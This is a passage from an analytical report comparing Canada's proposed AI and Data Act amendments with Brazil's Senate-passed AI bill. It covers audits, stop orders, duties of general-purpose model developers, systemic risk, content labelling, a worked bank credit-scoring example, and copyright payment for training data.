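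The department described the framework as a response to requests for clarity from organisations with many staff, and compared it to the quality management system in the EU's AI Act. The Canadian Bankers Association doubted that describing everybody's role was worth the effort, though it welcomed a clause that required companies to consider their size and the system's risks. AI Governance & Safety Canada thought the framework should also identify one legally liable person. It suggested copying Quebec's privacy law, which gives responsibility to the person with the highest authority in the organisation unless that person delegates it.

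### Audits, tests and orders to stop

The Commissioner could check how a company had classified its system, order it to hand over its accountability framework, and recommend changes to that framework. An audit required reasonable grounds to believe that the company had breached the Act, the regulations or an order, or was likely to do so. The Commissioner could then conduct the audit, order the company to audit itself, or make it pay for an independent auditor.

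When conducting their own audit, the Commissioner's staff could enter business premises, use the computers there, copy data and demand information, including confidential business information. They could also test the AI system or model directly. Under the 2022 bill, the minister could only order the company to conduct an audit or engage an auditor, as the comparison by Austin and colleagues shows.

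The amendments removed the minister's power under the 2022 bill to demand a company's detailed records whenever there were reasonable grounds to believe that a high-impact system could cause harm or biased output. Under the 2023 version, the Commissioner could require a test or see most of the company's records only after finding grounds to suspect a breach. The Commissioner might therefore have had no basis for auditing a developer that had done everything section 7 required, even if its model was still alarming. The amendments did not provide for routine government testing of new models, though regulations could perhaps have made it a condition of release.

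The Chamber of Commerce objected most strongly to the Commissioner's power to access a company's computer systems remotely. It feared espionage and security breaches, and thought that governments with poor human rights records might copy the power. It wanted Parliament to remove the power or, failing that, to exclude user data and source code. The proposal had some safeguards, although the Chamber said it lacked them. The Commissioner could enter a non-public system only with the knowledge of the person in charge, and for no longer than the audit required. But the section did not exclude user data or source code, and the department explained only that the Commissioner needed enhanced powers to investigate effectively.

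Only the minister could order a company to stop operating an AI system. Under section 16, the minister could order an audited company to correct a breach, and to withdraw the system or shut it down if there was no way to bring the company into compliance. Under section 17, the minister could stop a high-impact or general-purpose system without an audit or a breach, given reasonable grounds to believe that its use created "a risk of imminent and serious harm". The 2022 bill had given the minister a similar emergency power, but only over high-impact systems. Both sections referred to stopping *systems*, so the minister probably could not have used them to withdraw a model that was not part of a system, except perhaps through a general order to correct a breach.

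AI Governance & Safety Canada thought stop orders would probably be far better than fines at getting companies to comply. Sookman, in the Macdonald-Laurier Institute paper, objected that companies would have no right of appeal. They could presumably have asked the Federal Court to review an order, but courts usually give ministers some latitude in such cases.

Sookman, the bankers, the Chamber and AI Governance & Safety Canada all considered it a weakness that the Commissioner would have worked inside the industry department, which also promotes the AI industry. The department replied that the amendments let the Commissioner carry out key functions independently, such as refusing a minister's request for an audit if there were no grounds for one. But if the post was vacant, the minister would have exercised the Commissioner's powers.

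### Lighter duties for models

Sections 9 and 9.1 applied to a company that supplied a machine learning model on its own only if the model was for use in a high-impact system. Before first supplying it, the company needed measures for the model's training data and measures to identify, assess and mitigate the risk of biased output. It also had to prepare a model card, a document describing the model, and give it to everyone who received the model for such use. The sections did not require tests of the safeguards or a third-party assessment, and a company that supplied only models did not need an accountability framework.

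The only risk that section 9 named was biased output. The supplier of a model for software that ranks patients in an emergency ward would have had to address the risk that the model ranks some patients lower because of their race, but not the risk that it overlooks heart attacks in everyone equally. The maker of the triage software would have had to address that second risk, and might not know why the model makes the mistake. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's guide says that section 9 covers risks of "harm and biased output", but the section does not mention harm, so the omission may have been a drafting error. Regulations could probably have corrected it, because they could prescribe further measures.

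It is also uncertain how much a supplier can do about bias at this stage. Cohere cited three studies from 2021 and 2022 to argue that reducing or measuring bias in a model has no reliable effect on bias in the applications built from it. If so, the hiring software could still have disfavoured women even if the supplier had fully complied with section 9. The department expected the system's maker to use the model card to meet its own requirements.

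Sookman argued that section 9 regulated a technology instead of an application, and that it would burden academic researchers and open-source developers who were not organised to comply. He wrote that the EU's AI Act "does not directly target models themselves", which is hard to reconcile with his own account of the Act's duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. According to a Council of the European Union note from the negotiations, the Council had added provisions for general-purpose systems and the European Parliament had added provisions for foundation models. Sookman repeated his claim about the EU Act in June 2024, in a paper that quotes its final definition of a general-purpose AI model.

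His argument was stronger for ordinary models. The EU's duties cover general-purpose models, while section 9 would also have covered a small model that only sorts résumés. Even so, the duty was use-based, because it depended on the purpose for which the supplier offered the model.

Other critics found the terms confusing. Fasken's *Bill C-27*, a law-firm bulletin, noted that the definition of an AI system referred to "a model" but not to the defined term "machine learning model", so some models inside regulated systems might have carried no duties. The Chamber of Commerce considered the term unnecessary and wanted it removed. Cohere wanted to keep section 9 but limit it to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which would have excluded the résumé sorter and covered mainly the largest developers.

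### What the regulations would have decided

According to the *Gowling WLG Primer on AI Regulation in Canada* (Guilmain, Wagner and Antaki, 2024), the testing of safeguards was the only duty that would have applied before a general-purpose system's first release and did not depend on regulations.

| Duty before first release | What section 7 itself said | What it left to regulations |
|---|---|---|
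| Data | The developer must have measures for the data it used | What the measures must involve |
| Assessment | It must cover every reasonably foreseeable use | How to carry it out |
| Safeguards | They must address harm and biased output | What they must include |
| Tests | The developer must test the safeguards | Nothing specific |
| Human oversight | The system must have features that permit it | Which features |
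| Description | It must give capabilities, limitations and risks | Any further information |
| Detectable output | The developer must make best efforts | Any specific measures |
| Third-party assessment | It must cover all the other duties | Who qualifies and how to do it |

Section 7 would also have required developers to take "all measures prescribed by regulation", with no limit on what those might be. The cabinet would have made most of the regulations. If the section had come into force without any regulations, a developer could still have described its system and made its best efforts on detection, but nobody would have been qualified to do the third-party assessment.

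Sookman thought this gave the executive almost unlimited power over an important technology. He noted that a UK AI bill set out principles such as safety, transparency and fairness to guide regulators, whereas AIDA had no such principles for these duties. AI Governance & Safety Canada praised the same open-ended clause because regulators could use it to add licensing, public consultations or cybersecurity measures. But it considered requiring cabinet to approve the rules too slow and too political, and preferred an independent commission like the one that regulates nuclear safety. The department defended the arrangement as flexible enough to keep up with changes in the technology.

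It is therefore hard to tell from the text how demanding the regime would have been. Depending on how strict the regulations were, the assessment and testing duties could have required anything from a few existing company documents to something like the safety work that frontier developers do before a major release.

### One set of duties for every general-purpose system

Sookman's strongest comparison with foreign law was that section 7 did not divide general-purpose models into tiers by risk. The EU gives all providers of general-purpose models some transparency and copyright duties, but reserves heavier duties for models with systemic risk. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, concentrated on models with at least tens of billions of parameters that posed serious security risks, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons. Sookman thought the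 lack of tiers in section 7 would burden low-risk products and might lead some companies to keep their models out of Canada.

Some of his examples of systems that the definition would probably cover are doubtful. Companies usually design fitness apps and shopping recommendations, which he includes, for one field. His argument is stronger for translation and speech recognition, and a small company offering such a product would have needed the same third-party assessment as OpenAI.

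The department pointed to the power to make different rules for different types of system. Such rules could certainly have made a small developer's assessment shorter and cheaper, but it is less clear that they could have removed it, because the Act itself required one for every general-purpose system.

Cohere proposed reserving most of the duties in sections 7 and 8 for systems that posed a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It also wanted to move much of the remaining work to deployers, which would have relieved both large and small developers. Sookman was mainly concerned about small developers. He acknowledged that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta might have the staff and money to comply, though he expected them to find compliance complex and costly too.

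## What Brazil's Senate-passed bill requires of developers

Brazil's bill sorts general-purpose systems into tiers, as Sookman thought Canada should have done. Every developer of a general-purpose or generative system has a few duties, above all to assess the system's risk. A longer list of duties, mostly to prepare documents before release, applies only if the system poses systemic risk. The developer makes the first judgement about whether it does.

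The text that Gomes submitted to the Senate's AI committee on 3 December 2024 contains the full articles on these systems. The committee changed a few provisions before approving it. According to the bill's official record, the Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the full Senate then made one drafting adjustment, to the article on a public database of high-risk systems, and did not adopt the other amendments. The Chamber therefore presumably received the general-purpose articles as the committee left them, apart from any rewording in the revised text of 19 December.

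### The preliminary assessment

Under article 29, the developer of a general-purpose or generative system must make a "preliminary assessment" of the levels of risk it expects, including any systemic risk. The bill defines this as a simplified self-assessment, which a company makes before a system's use or release to find out which duties apply. The developer has to consider the uses it can reasonably expect, so a company that markets its assistant to hospitals could hardly leave out diagnosis. It must also consider the bill's criteria for high risk. (The December text gives the wrong section for these criteria, but it adds the words "High Risk", so the meaning is clear enough.)

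For other AI systems, the assessment is voluntary under Article 12, which says a developer, distributor or deployer "may" make one. A company that does so can expect some credit if a regulator later penalises it, and perhaps priority in conformity assessments. Gomes had changed the assessment from a compulsory procedure to a good practice, and defended the change as encouraging economic freedom.

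CGI.br, the committee of government, business, academic and civil-society members that guides internet policy in Brazil, calls this contradictory. In a March 2026 technical note, it argues that a risk-based law gives companies the job of assessing their own risks, and that a company cannot tell whether its system is prohibited or high-risk until it has done that assessment. CGI.br would make the assessment mandatory by changing "may" to "must", with a simpler procedure for small firms and templates from the regulator.

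This criticism applies to many customers of the developers covered by article 29, but not to the developers themselves, who must do the assessment. A firm that turns a model into hiring software knows far more than the developer about how the software will be used, yet it may skip the assessment. The firm would still have the duties that come with a high-risk system, but it could more easily overlook them.

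### What systemic risk means and who decides

The bill defines systemic risk as the potential adverse effects of general-purpose and generative AI with "a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights", in the translation by the legal-information service DataGuidance. Gomes's report describes generative systems as an addition to an article that had covered only general-purpose ones. This suggests that the definition covers either kind of system, although "and" could be read as requiring a system to be both.

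The word "potential" means that a developer cannot wait for somebody to suffer harm. "Significant" is much harder to apply because the definition gives no number or test for it. Social rights in Brazil's constitution include health, education and work, so a tutoring system used in most of a state's schools might qualify if it reliably taught some pupils less than others, but the same system in two schools probably would not.

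The bill also leaves unclear whether a developer should assess the system with or without its safeguards. For new categories of high-risk use, it directs regulators to take into account the mitigation measures already adopted and the expected benefits. The definition of systemic risk has no such instruction. A developer could therefore argue that its filters bring the remaining effects below "significant" and that it has none of the additional duties, which include documenting the tests that would show whether the filters work.

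Article 29 does not require the developer to send its assessment to the ANPD or wait for an answer. A sectoral regulator, such as the Central Bank, may ask to see it. The ANPD may reclassify a system after hearing the company. It may also order a fuller study, called an algorithmic impact assessment, which examines the system's effects on fundamental rights and how to reduce those effects.

This power seems to cover systemic risk as well as the bill's ordinary risk categories, because article 29 treats systemic risk as one of the levels the assessment is meant to identify. A developer might object that the chapter containing the power deals with prohibited and high-risk systems and never mentions systemic risk. Congress could have avoided this ambiguity by stating the power's scope explicitly.

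The ANPD, working with the other regulators, can also simplify or waive any duty in the general-purpose section, depending on the risk and the state of the technology. It could use this power to create something like a threshold by exempting systems below a certain size. But the power only allows it to relieve developers of duties, so the ANPD cannot use it to add tests to the list in article 30.

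### Before commercial release

If a system does pose systemic risk, article 30 requires its developer to do the following before releasing it for commercial purposes:

- describe the model;
- document the tests and analyses it carried out to identify and manage reasonably foreseeable risks, as appropriate and technically feasible;
- document the risks that remain after development and that it cannot mitigate;
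- use only training data that were collected and processed lawfully, and govern them properly, especially personal data;
- publish a summary of the training data;
- follow applicable standards for reducing energy use, resource use and waste;
- write technical documentation and instructions clear enough for the companies that will build on the system, distribute it or use it.

The provision on tests requires a record but does not specify which tests to run, who should run them or what result is good enough. Unlike Canada's section 7, it does not require tests of the safeguards or a third-party assessment. In Brazil, the developer of a model that sometimes encourages self-harm might be able to record this as a remaining risk and release the model anyway.

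A regulator could reasonably reply that the developer may list only risks it *cannot* mitigate, which implies that it must do something about those it can. The regulator could also cite Article 17, which requires every company in the chain to ensure that its systems are secure and respect people's rights, with the details left to regulations. A well-advised company would contest both arguments, because the first relies on an implication and the second on a very general duty.

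Article 31 of the 3 December text was more direct. It would have required developers of any generative system, with or without systemic risk, to take measures to identify, analyse and mitigate foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment, freedom of expression, access to information and the integrity of information. Gomes removed it at the opposition's request, according to the news outlet Brasil de Fato. A critic quoted there said the changes diluted the bill further but might prove harmless, because the integrity of information is still one of the law's stated foundations. That seems too hopeful, because a stated foundation can help a judge interpret the other articles but does not require developers to do anything before release.

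The bill requires developers to publish only the summary of the training data. Article 30 does not require them to file the other documents with the ANPD, which would presumably have to ask for them under its inspection powers. Users would get less information than under the Canadian amendments, because the instructions required by the Brazilian bill are for other companies, not the public.

A developer can meet most of the listed requirements by writing a document, but not the requirement to use only lawful data. If part of the training data turns out to be unlawful, the developer may face expensive retraining. Read strictly, the word "only" would exclude any model trained on a large copy of the web that contained some personal data without a legal basis. Regulators would probably look for adequate procedures instead of perfect data, and the bill's reference to "adequate" governance partly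 supports that approach. Brazil's data protection law already applies to training on personal data, whether or not the model poses systemic risk, and the bill has separate copyright rules.

The energy provision is much weaker. It sets no limit on consumption and refers to "applicable" standards, so it would be hard to hold a developer at fault where no standard exists.

Article 30 applies whether a system stands alone or is built into another product, and it expressly includes systems released under free and open-source licences. But it covers only release for commercial purposes, so a university that gives a model away may fall outside it, even if businesses later download the model. The same may be true under Canada's trade requirement.

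### Helping the companies that build on a model

The bill requires developers that let other companies build on their systems, through a programming interface or a similar arrangement, to cooperate with those companies in reducing risks and respecting the rights in the bill. This duty lasts for as long as the developer provides and supports the service, and it applies whether or not the system poses systemic risk. In Brazil, the small personnel-software firm that could only ask its supplier for test results would have a legal basis for the request.

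It might still not get much, because the bill does not list what the developer has to hand over, and Gomes added the words "to the extent of their participation" to make clear that each company answers for its own part. If the finished system is high-risk, a second, more specific provision in article 18 requires companies in the chain to give one another the necessary information and the technical access and assistance that they could reasonably expect. The Senado Federal's record shows that Senator Esperidião Amin proposed deleting the words on technical access, but the amendment failed.

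However, Article 18 protects trade secrets. Developers often treat details of their training data and safety tests as secret, and those are the details a customer is most likely to need. The article does not specify who decides whether a claim of secrecy is justified.

The general duty to cooperate suits a hosted service better than open weights. It lasts while the developer provides and supports the service, and a developer that has published a model's weights may no longer support it. A firm that downloads the weights would have to rely on the published instructions, if the developer had to write any, unless the firm's own product was high-risk.

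### Measures against prohibited uses

Article 13 prohibits some AI systems and uses, including systems meant to induce people to harm themselves or others, systems for producing child sexual abuse material, autonomous weapons, abusive social scoring by public authorities, and real-time facial recognition in public places, except for some police work. Several of these bans depend on a system's purpose, so they do not easily apply to general-purpose assistants, which are not built for these uses.

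The same article also requires developers of AI systems to adopt measures to curb the use of their systems for the prohibited purposes. The developer of an image generator, for instance, would have to take steps to stop users from making sexual images of children, such as removing such images from the training data, blocking requests and checking results. The bill does not say how well the measures must work, but the duty applies whether or not the system poses systemic risk, and it does not refer to any future regulation. It is probably the clearest safety duty the bill places on every general-purpose developer.

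Zanatta and Rielli interpret the bans broadly. They read the bill as forbidding an app that helps young people make intoxicants from household cleaning products, as well as the distribution of language models that can imitate characters and encourage harmful behaviour. They cite the death of a 14-year-old in the United States after compulsive use of a chatbot. The app is an easy case because its maker designed it for a harmful purpose, but a language model does not obviously have such a purpose just because it can encourage harm. The ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities supports their interpretation because it covers systems with that "objective or effect", so a companion chatbot that took advantage of lonely teenagers might be unlawful whatever its maker intended.

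CGI.br proposes that the bill's prohibited list include systems for making nude or sexual images of people without their consent. It notes that the bill protects children from such images but has no equivalent clause for women, who are more than 90% of the targets of sexual deepfakes, according to a study it cites. If Congress agreed, developers of general-purpose image models would also have to act against this use, because their duty covers everything on the list.

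### Labelling synthetic content

The bill requires every system that generates synthetic content, including text, images, audio and video, to put an identifier in that content. The identifier should let people check whether the content is authentic, or where it came from and how it has been changed. The requirement covers even a single-purpose voice cloner, which Canada's section 7 would probably have missed.

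The article requires the system to include the identifier but does not specify whether the developer or the deployer is responsible. Cohere and the Canadian government disagreed about this, since a customer can remove the developer's mark. The article leaves the details to regulations, which would have to settle who is responsible when that happens.

Brazil's bill would partly address Cohere's complaint about the cost of tools by requiring the ANPD and a council of regulators to provide a library of software to help companies comply, ideally using a widely recognised international standard. The library could help small firms mark images, but ordinary text is harder to mark reliably. The bill would allow labels for artistic, cultural and entertainment works to go in the credits or metadata, provided there is no risk of spreading false information.

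### Incidents, codes and self-regulation

Once a system is on the market, the general-purpose section requires little beyond cooperation. It has no equivalent of the Canadian duties to keep testing a system's safeguards and to stop the system if they fail. A separate chapter requires developers, distributors and deployers to report serious security incidents, such as those that endanger life, interrupt critical infrastructure or seriously violate fundamental rights. The regulator can then order the company to limit or reverse the incident's effects. The duty to report begins only after the regulator sets a deadline and defines what counts as serious.

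Codes of good practice could matter more than the bill's brief articles on them suggest. Developers may write or join a code to show that they comply with article 30. The ANPD approves the codes for general-purpose AI. Joining is voluntary, but regulators can treat it as a sign of good faith when deciding penalties.

Companies may also form a non-profit association to regulate themselves. The association could set technical criteria, adopt certification schemes, decide how the bill's governance requirements apply in particular contexts, and receive reports about risks from its members or anyone else. Competition law would still apply, and members could not exchange commercially sensitive information.

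Since article 30 does not say which tests a developer should run, an approved code might set the standard in practice. Frontier developers have the most experience with such tests, so they would probably write much of the code. That is not necessarily bad, because a code can be more detailed than a statute and easier to update. But the ANPD would need staff who could tell a demanding test from an easy one. A developer that disliked the code could also decline to join it and demonstrate compliance another way.

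### Which duties wait for rules

| Duty | Who has it | Does it need further rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary assessment | Every developer of general-purpose or generative AI | No |
| Measures against prohibited uses | Every AI developer | No |
| Cooperation with companies that build on the system | Every general-purpose or generative developer that offers its system for this | No |
| Model description, test records, remaining risks, instructions | Only developers of systems with systemic risk | No |
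| Lawful and well-governed training data | Only developers of systems with systemic risk, under this bill | No |
| Summary of training data | Only developers of systems with systemic risk | Yes |
| Energy and resource use | Only developers of systems with systemic risk | It depends on existing standards |
| Identifier in synthetic content | Anyone responsible for a system that generates it | Yes |
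| Reports of serious incidents | Every developer, distributor and deployer | Yes, on deadlines and severity |
| Codes and self-regulation | Nobody; they are voluntary | The ANPD approves general-purpose codes |

More of the bill's requirements would take effect without regulations than under Canada's section 7. But the duties that apply only to systemic risk depend on the word "significant", which the bill hardly explains. Until the ANPD or a court defines it, a developer could conclude in good faith that its system does not qualify.

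The ANPD seems to have the power to regulate the training of general-purpose models. The bill allows it to issue general rules on AI and gives it full regulatory powers over any economic activity that has no regulator of its own, which presumably includes training these models. Banking has its own regulator, so this provision does not give the ANPD full powers over a bank's use of them.

### Where Brazilian analysts see strengths and gaps

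The bill's Brazilian supporters mostly praise it for matching duties to risk. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025), a coalition of digital-rights groups, explains that the heaviest obligations fall on those who create the greatest risks to fundamental rights. CGI.br agrees, and points out that the bill adds few duties to those in other laws for systems that are not high-risk, generative or general-purpose. It also welcomes the special treatment for start-ups, small companies and research institutions.

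Zanatta and Rielli recall that in 2021 and 2022 much of the private sector wanted a law of general principles, without duties that vary by risk. They thought such a law would be ineffective and were pleased that the Senate kept specific rules for prohibited and high-risk systems. Their organisation objected in November 2024 when Gomes weakened some of the obligations for high-risk systems, but it supported the final text.

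This praise fits the rules on high-risk uses better than those on general-purpose AI. A company with a high-risk system has to study its effects, test it and give people a way to challenge its decisions. A developer whose model poses systemic risk mainly has to keep records, and at least at first, the developer itself decides whether its model poses that risk.

CGI.br's other main objection is to article 77, which leaves the regulation of AI for moderating online content to a future law. CGI.br wants the article deleted because such systems can restrict freedom of expression and the article would prevent regulators from classifying them as high-risk.

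### A bank and a foreign model

Suppose a bank in Curitiba wants to score loan applicants. It pays a foreign developer for access to a language model through an API. The model processes bank statements and proof of income, and the bank's software turns its output into a score. Loan officers approve or refuse applications based largely on that score.

The bank is a deployer because it uses the system for its own benefit. It is also the developer of the scoring system because it built the system for a service it offers under its own name. It would still be the developer if it had bought a ready-made assistant and used it for credit scoring, because under the bill a deployer that changes a system's purpose becomes its developer. The foreign company remains the developer of the underlying general-purpose system. The bank's scoring tool is probably not general-purpose, because it produces only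 a score.

Most of the bank's duties depend on whether the tool is high-risk, which the bill does not settle. The original 2023 bill listed credit scoring as high-risk, according to Campos Thomaz's *Memorando Projeto de lei sobre inteligencia artificial no Brasil* (2023), a law-firm memorandum. Later versions dropped credit scoring from the list, and CGI.br (2024) included the omission among the controversial points in a July 2024 presentation.

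The December text includes systems that assess people's eligibility for "essential" private services. Whether a loan is essential is debatable. A current account may be essential, since many people need one to receive their wages, but a loan for a second car hardly is. Sectoral regulators would draw up the lists, so the decision would probably fall to the Central Bank. The lending bank could also petition for an exemption, using its preliminary assessment as evidence. The bill exempts intermediate technology that does not influence the result, but the bank would have difficulty arguing that its tool qualifies, because its officers rely on the score.

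If the tool is not high-risk, the bank has few duties under the bill. Applicants have the right to know when they are interacting with an AI system and not to suffer unlawful discrimination. Brazil's data protection law already lets people request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing, as the Minas Gerais industry federation (FIEMG) notes in *Privacidade em Pauta*. But that rule might not cover the bank's decisions, because its officers are involved in them. FIEMG accepts that limiting the bill's stronger rights to high-risk systems leaves people affected by other systems with less protection, but considers the limit justified because human review is expensive.

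If the tool is high-risk, the work divides roughly as follows.

| Task | The bank | The model's developer |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risk | Make an algorithmic impact assessment before release and keep it up to date | Make a preliminary assessment of the general-purpose system |
| Test | Check the tool's accuracy, reliability and safety, and look for discriminatory results | Document its own tests, if the model poses systemic risk |
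| Inform others | Explain results to applicants | Give the bank information and reasonable technical help; write instructions if there is systemic risk |
| Review decisions | Let applicants contest a refusal and obtain human review | Nothing directly |
| Govern data | Handle applicants' data lawfully | Use lawful training data and publish a summary, if there is systemic risk |

The bank only has to make reasonable efforts to meet these duties, judged by the state of the technology, and regulators can relax several of them. The bank must share its impact assessment with the sectoral regulator, and the conclusions become public except for trade secrets. The developer might also have to meet high-risk requirements if it sold the model specifically for credit scoring. If it sold general access, the high-risk duties belong mainly to the bank, because the bank chose to use the model for credit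 scoring.

The Central Bank would probably supervise the bank, and the ANPD the developer. ITS Rio's *IA no Setor Financeiro* (2024), a study of the bill alongside existing financial rules, argues that a general AI law and sectoral regulation can be reconciled. The bill creates a council of regulators to reconcile them. One practical problem for the council would be that an error in the model might show up only in the bank's lending records, which the ANPD would not routinely see.

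Suppose the bank refuses a street vendor whose regular income arrives in many small payments. If the vendor asks why, the bank can say that the score was low because the model classified the income as unstable, but it may not know why the model did so. The bank can ask the developer, who may answer that the details are secret or that it does not know either.

The bank still owes the vendor an explanation and, on request, a human review. The bill leaves liability to existing consumer and civil law. If the vendor sues, the judge must reverse the burden of proof when the vendor is in a weaker position to prove the case or when the way the system works makes proof excessively difficult. The bank would then have to show that it was not at fault, which may require evidence that only the developer has.

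## Brazil's copyright duties on companies that train models

The copyright section of Brazil's AI bill, articles 62 to 66, imposes the bill's most direct cost on model training. A company that trains a model on protected works must disclose them, leave out works whose owners refuse, and pay for the rest. These duties also cover related rights, such as those of performers, and apply whether or not the model poses systemic risk. *Indicação 76/2026*, a motion by the lawyer Silvia Gandelman (2026) to the lawyers' institute IAB, reproduces the articles as the Senate passed them.

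### Disclosure and refusal

Article 62 requires a developer that used protected content to publish a summary of it on an easily accessible website. This requirement is wider than the duty in article 30 to summarise training data, which applies only to systems with systemic risk. The developer may withhold trade secrets, and the level of detail depends on future regulations. If the regulations accept a list of large web collections, a novelist could read the summary and still not know whether the developer used a particular book.

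A copyright owner who cannot show that a company used a work will struggle to get paid for it. *Contribuições da EGEDA Brasil para o PL 2338/2023*, Schirru's submission for a society that collects royalties for audiovisual works, therefore asks for more detail than other countries require, including when the developer collected the data and whether it was behind a paywall. The submission also suggests requiring companies to answer authors' questions about particular works by a deadline or face penalties. Otherwise, companies could plead secrecy to avoid both disclosure and payment.

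Article 64 lets owners prohibit the use of their works in developing AI systems, except where the research exception applies. It does not specify whether an owner has to write to each developer, join a register or put a machine-readable notice on a website. If the prohibition comes after training, the developer may still owe damages, but the article does not require it to retrain the model or take it off the market.

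The bill's articles do not require owners' consent for all commercial development, although the Rio Times' *Brazil A.I. Copyright Law Could Deter Investment, Critics Warn* says they do. The Secretaria de Direitos Autorais e Intelectuais' *Direitos de autor e direitos conexos no PL 2338/2023* (2025), a presentation by the culture ministry's copyright office, lists a right to opt out and a right to payment, and shows no article that requires prior authorisation. However, Brazil's 1998 copyright law does require it, and the bill does not state whether article 64 replaces that rule for training. An owner who has not opted out could still argue that they have not consented.

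### The research exception

Article 63 allows scientific, research and educational institutions, museums, public archives and libraries to use automated mining of protected works for research and AI development. They need lawful access and a non-commercial purpose. They may use only what the purpose requires, and must not harm the owners' economic interests or compete with the normal exploitation of the works.

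The exception does not cover institutions linked to or controlled by a for-profit supplier of AI systems. The copyright office calls this a clause against data laundering. Without it, a company could pay a non-profit to assemble a dataset under the exception and then train a commercial model on it. The office wants the Chamber to strengthen the clause, but Schirru wants to narrow it because Brazilian universities often have ties to private companies, and the country's innovation law encourages such ties. Read literally, the clause might disqualify a university for sharing one laboratory with an AI supplier. Schirru would exclude only institutions in which such a company holds a majority stake or has decision-making power. This test is clearer, but a company could get round it by funding a non-profit without controlling it.

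Book publishers want the exception removed. ABDR, an association concerned with the copying of books, told deputies that the exception breaches the "three-step test" in international copyright treaties, according to slides in the Câmara dos Deputados' *Audiência Pública Projeto de Lei 2338/2023* (2025). The test allows exceptions only in certain special cases, and only if they neither conflict with normal exploitation of a work nor unreasonably prejudice its owner. ABDR is right that the list of institutions is long. It also argues that the exception affects owners' rights over distribution and communication to the public, but article 63 expressly forbids institutions to display or disseminate the works.

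### Who pays, and when

Article 65 requires payment from any developer, distributor or deployer that uses protected content in "mining, training or development". Usually that is the company that trained the model. A firm that downloads open weights and trains them further on a newspaper's archive would have to pay for using the archive, but probably not for the works the original developer used.

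Article 65 as passed does not limit the duty to pay to commercial systems, although some accounts do. Congresso em Foco's *Parecer de regulamentação da inteligência artificial busca proteger direitos autorais*, for example, describes payment as due for systems that companies make available commercially. Under the text as passed, a company that trained a model and gave away the weights would also have to pay unless it qualified for the research exception. Even a university might have to pay, because article 65 does not mention that exception. Schirru proposes a sentence exempting research uses from the rest of the section, which would remove the doubt.

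The duty therefore arises from using works in training, even without a sale. Release still matters because the bill exempts research and development done before it. Most likely, a company incurs the debt when it trains the model, but the AI bill requires it to pay only once it releases the system or starts using it in a service.

Companies may also have to pay for uses other than training, because the section defines "development" to include the "application" of AI systems. If a chatbot fetches a news article to answer a question, the newspaper could argue that article 65 covers that use, even if the chatbot's developer never trained on the article.

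### How much they pay, and to whom

The bill sets no rate for payments to copyright owners. Owners can negotiate directly or through collecting societies, and can license their works for free. The payment calculation must be reasonable and proportionate and take account of relevant factors. Article 65 names two of these factors, the size of the company and how far the system's output competes with the original works. A large company whose music generator displaces recorded songs would therefore owe more than a start-up whose software only sorts them by genre. The section does not name anyone to set the amount if the parties cannot agree.

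Schirru warns that individual authors could receive negligible amounts if paid in proportion to each work's share of the training data. For example, if a developer paid 100 million reais for a training set of ten trillion words, the share for a novel of 100,000 words would be one real. Direct licensing would probably favour owners of large catalogues. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright in Brazil in 2025* (2025) adds that the bill mainly benefits rightholders, who are often companies, and does not expressly mention authors or artists. The copyright office wants creators to have a right to payment that they cannot waive or transfer.

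Copyright owners can claim payment only if they live in Brazil or in a country that gives Brazilians equivalent protection. The Rio Times describes the rules in the European Union, Japan and the United States as more permissive than Brazil's proposal. If so, most American and European owners would presumably receive nothing, and a developer that trained mainly on English text would owe much less than if every owner could claim. The restriction covers only payment, so a publisher in New York could still refuse to let developers use its books.

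### A model trained abroad

The articles do not specify whether a company must pay if it trains a model abroad and then offers it in Brazil, which is the only case relevant to most frontier developers.

The copyright office's presentation states that a foreign company has to respect Brazilian law if it wants to offer products and services in Brazil, even if mining and training take place in countries without copyright protection. The bill gives this view some support, because it defines a developer partly by the intention to put a system on the market, and article 65 does not limit payment to training in Brazil.

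A foreign developer would reply that article 65 requires payment for the use of works in training, and that its training took place under American law, in Oregon for example. Copyright law generally applies country by country, and the bill's opening articles refer to the governance, development and use of AI systems "in Brazil". The office's statement is one government body's interpretation, and a court need not follow it.

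| Case | If the duty depends on where training takes place | If it depends on offering the system in Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and offered in Brazil | The developer pays | The developer pays |
| Trained abroad, offered in Brazil | The developer does not pay | The developer pays |
| Trained in Brazil, offered only abroad | The developer pays | The developer probably does not pay |
| Trained abroad, then trained further and sold by a Brazilian firm | The Brazilian firm pays for the works it added | The Brazilian firm pays for those works; the original developer also pays if it offers the model in Brazil |

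If the duty depended only on where training took place, it would fall mostly on Brazilian companies and largely miss the foreign developers that artists worry about most. A sentence in article 65 could settle whether the place of training is the only test, but the Senate did not include one.

Schirru also suggests a fee on subscriptions, or a tax on the revenue of generative AI companies that sell their systems in Brazil. Because the charge would depend on sales, nobody would have to establish where a company trained its model or which works it used. It would also cover models trained by distillation, meaning on the output of another model, which may have no direct link to the original books or films. The money could go into a fund for authors, independent producers, open repositories and public investment in AI. However, a developer that had licensed everything it used might pay twice, unless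 the law gave it a credit.

### Whether payment would push training offshore

The Brazilian software association ABES, agribusiness groups and others argue that if training in Brazil is more expensive and legally uncertain, companies will train their models elsewhere and sell the finished products in Brazil, making the country a consumer of AI instead of a producer. According to The Rio Times, this coalition wants Congress either to remove the copyright provisions or to copy the EU's approach, which allows commercial text and data mining unless the copyright owner opts out.

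The 23 billion reais (about 4.1 billion US dollars) cited in this argument comes from the government's Brazilian AI Plan for 2024 to 2028, which is meant to fund computing infrastructure and Portuguese-language models. It is planned public spending, not an estimate of the investment that the copyright rules would drive away. Supporters of payment cite the same figure, but they say the money would be wasted if AI companies could take creative works for free.

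Critics also point to Redata, a programme of tax incentives for data centres, and see little point in building them if copyright makes training models there too expensive. But a data centre can also run models for Brazilian banks and hospitals without training any, and would seldom owe anything under article 65 for doing so.

The argument that companies would move training abroad depends on how courts would treat foreign training. A company would gain little by training in Chile if it had to pay whenever it offered its model in Brazil, but it would have an incentive to leave if it had to pay only for training done in Brazil. Even under the copyright office's interpretation, some incentive might remain, because a foreign company could be harder to pursue. The payment is also only one consideration in choosing a site, along with electricity, chips and staff, and nobody can yet calculate it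 because the bill sets no rate.

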